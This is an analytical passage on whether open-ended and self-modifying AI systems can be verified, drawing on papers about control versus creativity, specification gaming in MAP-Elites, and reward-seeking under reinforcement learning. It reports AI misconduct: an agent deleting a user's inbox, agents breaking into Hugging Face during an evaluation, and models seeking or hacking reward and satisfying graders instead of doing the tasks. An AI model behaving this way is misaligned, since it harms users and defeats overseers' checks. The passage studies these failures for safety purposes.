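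If a bad change gets through, restoring the earlier version may not be enough. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a rollback undoes only the effects the recovery system was designed to cover. The customer-service agent could delete its mistaken belief about refunds, but that would not recover the money it had already paid out. The paper recommends separate authorization and spending limits for actions with serious consequences.

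## The argument from open-endedness: search without a fixed goal

An agent that changes after release is hard to recheck, but its owners at least know what task it is meant to improve at. Open-ended search often has no such goal, and some researchers argue that this makes what it produces harder to verify in principle, not just with today's tools.

### Why creativity and control might conflict

Ecoffet and colleagues begin with the gap between what a designer wants and what a search rewards. The ideal objective is what the designer hopes to get, including the absence of harm, and the explicit incentives are what the algorithm selects for. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also have their own incentives, meaning whatever they in effect pursue. A species can pursue things that its search process never rewarded. For example, people use birth control even though biological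 evolution selects for survival and reproduction.

Someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy directly. In open-ended search, the incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will prove creative, such as rewarding novelty in the hope that useful robots will turn up. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer's position to that of someone who regulates an economy or allocates research funds. From there, the argument has three steps:

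1. People use open-ended search because it can produce things that nobody foresaw.
2. The designer influences those products only indirectly, through incentives and conditions whose long-run effects are hard to predict.
3. Tightening the conditions until the results are predictable would remove much of the reason for using such a search.

Control and creativity are therefore in tension. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, which brings progress but also new weapons. The other has a central agency that decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, which probably stifles their work.

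To reach a conclusion about verification, the argument needs another premise, which Ecoffet and colleagues do not state. This premise, the weakest part of the argument, is that someone has to write a specification before the search runs and can't specify anything that nobody has foreseen.

Ecoffet and colleagues treat the conflict between open-endedness and control as an open question, and they give examples of control both succeeding and failing. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, so later selection can reshape what an open-ended process has produced. But "killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production, and the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues also doubt that close control is always desirable, because much of what people value, such as justice and creativity,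 depends on humans pursuing more than reproduction. This offers little reassurance to someone who has to verify an agent, since an agent can also depart from its incentives in harmful ways.

### Safety as a property over time

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that safety must precede the deployment of open-ended AI agents. They adopt the definition of open-endedness as novelty and learnability for an observer, and add a definition of safety. Let h(A) be the harm an artifact A does and M_t what the observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is

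$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[\,h(A) \mid M_t\,]$$

and an artifact is acceptable if this is no more than a threshold ε. Certification over time fails if

$$\exists\, t < t' < t^{*}: \quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^{*}}) > \varepsilon$$

Under this formula, a system can produce an acceptable artifact and later an unacceptable one. A system that makes scientific discoveries might produce harmless ones for a long time and then one that helps someone build a biological weapon. A certificate for an open-ended process therefore has to cover its future products as well as those already inspected.

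It leaves out the most worrying case, however, which is an artifact that the observer considers acceptable in advance and finds to be dangerous only after learning more. Both risks are estimates made at time t, so in the case it does cover, the observer already considers the later artifact too dangerous and could stop the system before it produces it.

Open-endedness does not imply rising risk either. Novelty makes later artifacts harder to predict, but a program that composes ever stranger melodies can meet that condition without harming anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel formula about alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. Learnability also helps the verifier, because an observer who keeps studying the system predicts its later artifacts better than one who has stopped. Open-endedness, as defined here, therefore weakens a one-time certificate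 much more than it weakens continued monitoring, although the newest artifact may always be hard to predict.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that no open-ended system can maximise safety, speed and novelty together, and that improving any two necessarily worsens the third. Their example is the agent framework OpenClaw, whose public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-ons within about 60 days of launch. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. But the trade-off is better described as a common pressure on developers than as a law, because a software registry can outgrow its security review without any search for novelty, and a faster automatic checker would increase speed without reducing safety.

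### The elbow-walking robot and the disabled gripper

Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes includes two cases that help test whether unforeseen behavior must be unverifiable. Both come from MAP-Elites, the algorithm that fills a grid with the best solution it can find of each kind.

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury. To prepare it, they evolved a large repertoire of gaits in simulation and sorted them by how much each foot touched the ground. If cᵢ(t) is 1 when foot i is on the ground at time t and 0 when it isn't, the six coordinates of a gait that lasts T time steps are

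$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_i(t), \qquad i = 1,\dots,6$$

The algorithm looked for the fastest gait at every combination of these values. One combination had all six equal to zero, which meant walking without ever putting a foot down. The team thought this was impossible, but a video of the evolved solution showed the robot lying on its back and walking on its elbows, with its feet in the air.

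The gait surprised everyone, but it met the specification exactly. A program can confirm that all six values in the contact record are zero without a definition of an elbow. If the team had also needed the robot to stay upright, a limit on body tilt would have ruled out this gait and every other upside-down one. The person writing a specification has to name the property that matters, which is much easier than imagining every way to violate it.

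In the other case, researchers used the same algorithm to collect ways for a robot arm to move a box around a table. In one experiment, they disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box clumsily. Some of the evolved movements instead struck the box with the gripper at an angle that forced the fingers apart, so that they held the box firmly. The arm could then carry it to almost any position within reach.

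Here the search defeated a restriction, but the restriction existed only as an assumption. The researchers had disabled the gripper's own movement and inferred that it would stay shut. A proof that the controller never sends the gripper a command would have been valid and beside the point. A useful requirement would refer to the fingers themselves. If w is the gap between them and w₀ the gap when the gripper is closed, it is

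$$\Box\,(w = w_0)$$

where □ again means "at every moment". Any simulator that tracks the fingers could check this, and the trick would have failed the check the first time it worked. Writing the requirement does not depend on foreseeing the trick, but it does depend on noticing that "the gripper stays closed" is a requirement at all.

The strongest form of the argument from open-endedness is that designers rely on more assumptions than they can list, and a search rewarded for variety will try behaviours that break some of them. Directed search also breaks such assumptions. Thompson's circuit, for example, used physical effects that a logical model leaves out. Open-ended search probably breaks more of them because it tries a wider range of behaviours, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

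### Prohibitions and fixed rules

A team can often check that a system never does something forbidden without knowing what the system is for. It can also verify that unforeseen products meet a positive requirement whenever one standard applies to all of them. For example, nobody can say which theorem an automated search will prove next, but the proof checker Lean applies the same rules to every proof, so its verdict is just as reliable when the theorem is unexpected.

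Enforcement matters as much as the wording of the rule. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that was told to ask before acting on a user's email. During a long session, the agent's working text was automatically shortened and the instruction was lost. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely. Sheth and colleagues present this as an example of unpredictability, but the user had foreseen the danger and written the right rule. A permission check in the mail software would have enforced that rule even after the agent lost the instruction. Sheth and colleagues include rules among their proposed remedies, though they point out that rules cannot cover every unsafe behaviour.

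Obeying a prohibition during the search is harder than enforcing it on the results. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark called selective discovery for the harder task. The algorithm receives lists of wanted and unwanted cells in a MAP-Elites grid and has to find high-scoring solutions for the wanted cells without ever discovering one for an unwanted cell. In a simpler version, novelty search has to find as many behaviours as possible without ever running a robot that hits a wall.

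An ordinary filter can run candidates and discard those that crash. That is fine in simulation, but a physical robot or an agent with access to real accounts may do damage before it is discarded. The search then has to predict whether a candidate is safe before running it, which is hardest for candidates least like those already tried.

One approach, which Sheth and colleagues borrow from reinforcement learning, is to explore only near behaviours already known to be safe. Suppose a behaviour is safe when some measure of danger stays below a limit, and a tested behaviour x is below the limit by a margin m. If the measure changes by at most L for each unit of distance between behaviours, then every behaviour within

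$$d = \frac{m}{L}$$

of x is safe as well. Testing one of these can extend the safe region further. But if every path from upright walking to elbow-walking passed through violent falls, a search restricted in this way would never get there. The robot would avoid the falls and the team would lose the gait. The conflict between control and creativity is clearest in this setting, where trying something out is itself dangerous.

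### What archives bring to light

An archive gives people many solutions to inspect, and its layout can reveal mistaken assumptions. The team noticed elbow-walking because it filled a cell they expected to stay empty. A search that kept only the fastest gait would have discarded it. The gripper's trick was also visible, because the box reached places where pushing alone should not have been able to put it. Before a run, a team can mark the cells it considers impossible, then investigate any that fill up.

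Inspection has practical limits. If each foot's contact time has five levels, the gait grid has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and watching a one-minute video of each would take about 260 hours. The grid also separates solutions only by the features someone chose. Two gaits with the same foot contact can differ in how much strain they put on the motors, and the archive keeps only the faster one.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring how unpredictable a particular search is by running it for a fixed period, copying its state and continuing the copies with different random seeds. The more similar the copies' outputs are, the better one run predicts another. Sheth and colleagues expect the outputs to diverge widely because small early differences can cascade, and they warn that this also makes it hard to establish why a particular artifact appeared. However, they accept that open-ended methods can help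 with safety by generating varied attacks on other AI systems.

### Varied environments and strategies that work everywhere

Many open-ended systems produce new environments or tasks as well as new agents. This should discourage narrow exploits, because a trick that works in only one of n equally weighted environments can add at most 1/n of the score range to an agent's average. But the same pressure also favours anything that works in all of them, including general ways of pleasing an evaluator.

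Selection can spread a trait that no one rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a population's average trait changes. If w is a candidate's reproductive success, z is its trait and offspring inherit the trait unchanged, then

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Suppose 20% of candidates have some habit and score 0.8 on average, while the rest average 0.5. If each candidate's number of offspring is proportional to its score, 0.16/0.56, or about 29%, of the next generation will have the habit, even if the habit did not cause the higher scores. The study trained a small artificial policy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and varied the correlation between a trait and the rewarded quality while keeping the reward function fixed. Positively correlated traits became more common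 and negatively correlated ones became less common, as the equation predicts.

Such changes may be predictable from measurements of the starting model, even when they surprise its designers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how common a behaviour will be after reinforcement learning from how common it was beforehand and how much advantage it has under the reward, which was more accurate than using the earlier frequency alone. A related equation for the reward, with its one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gain in each component of the reward across 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79. This approach works best when the reward is known and the behaviours already occur and are ones someone has thought to measure. A search that keeps producing new behaviours will often fail to meet these conditions.

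More varied training may encourage unwelcome behaviour. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They verified it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

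Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the intuition that a way of thinking useful in many contexts gets reinforced in more of them. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, makes the idea mathematical. In a simplified version, a model reasons about what its grader wants in a share p of its attempts. These attempts initially score g more than the others, and the advantage shrinks at rate λ as the model learns each task directly. There are n environments, learning proceeds at speed κ, and a fraction τ of the reinforcement that reward-seeking receives in one environment carries over to each of the others. By the end of training, the log-odds of reward-seeking have risen by

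$$\Delta \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\kappa g}{\lambda}\,\big[\,1+(n-1)\,\tau\,\big]$$

With κg/λ = 1 and τ = 0.1, reward-seeking must start above 27% to become the majority strategy in one environment, but a starting share of 0.002% is enough with 101 environments. This effect depends on reward-seeking having an advantage to begin with, and on direct skills not carrying over between tasks better than reward-seeking does. If they did, variety would favour doing the work directly. *Physics of RL* cautions against taking its details too seriously, and it leaves out complications such as direct skill also helping a model that reasons about its grader.

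Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a model can seek reward without hacking it. The model may notice that it could hard-code the answers to a set of tests, reason that a grader would probably catch this, and solve the problem properly. As with o3, its good behaviour then depends on what it believes about the grader. More varied tests would remove many narrow exploits but might leave the reward-seeking in place, or even strengthen it.

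Meinke considers reward-seeking common in current models. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded that act, so the agents must have derived it from pursuing a high score. But reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the finding that o3 increasingly sided with its grader during training. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. One negative result in another model does not overturn the finding for o3, but it does mean that variety alone is a poor predictor of what a given training run will produce.

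### What the developers of two recent systems checked

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated a simple ecosystem whose inhabitants revise their own reward functions as conditions change. In experiments where survival required adapting, the inhabitants gave up a behaviour that had been rewarding at first but had become harmful, and they responded appropriately to new items in their surroundings. Bailey could judge this adaptation by survival, which is observable however the rewards change. High reward alone would have been weak evidence of adaptation, because the inhabitants were altering the rewards themselves.

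Absolute-Zero, the 2025 method in which a language model sets its own coding problems, checks each problem as it arises. The model proposes a short program and an input, and ordinary software runs the program to obtain the correct output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain forbidden modules or give different outputs on repeated runs. If the model then solves a problem in a share s of its attempts, the proposal earns

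$$r = \begin{cases} 1-s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

Problems that are hard but possible therefore earn the highest reward, and the supply of problems has no fixed end. Nobody knows the individual problems in advance, but the software can verify the answer to each one. Shao and colleagues still found that models trained this way became less safe. The answer checks did not test whether a model would refuse a harmful request.
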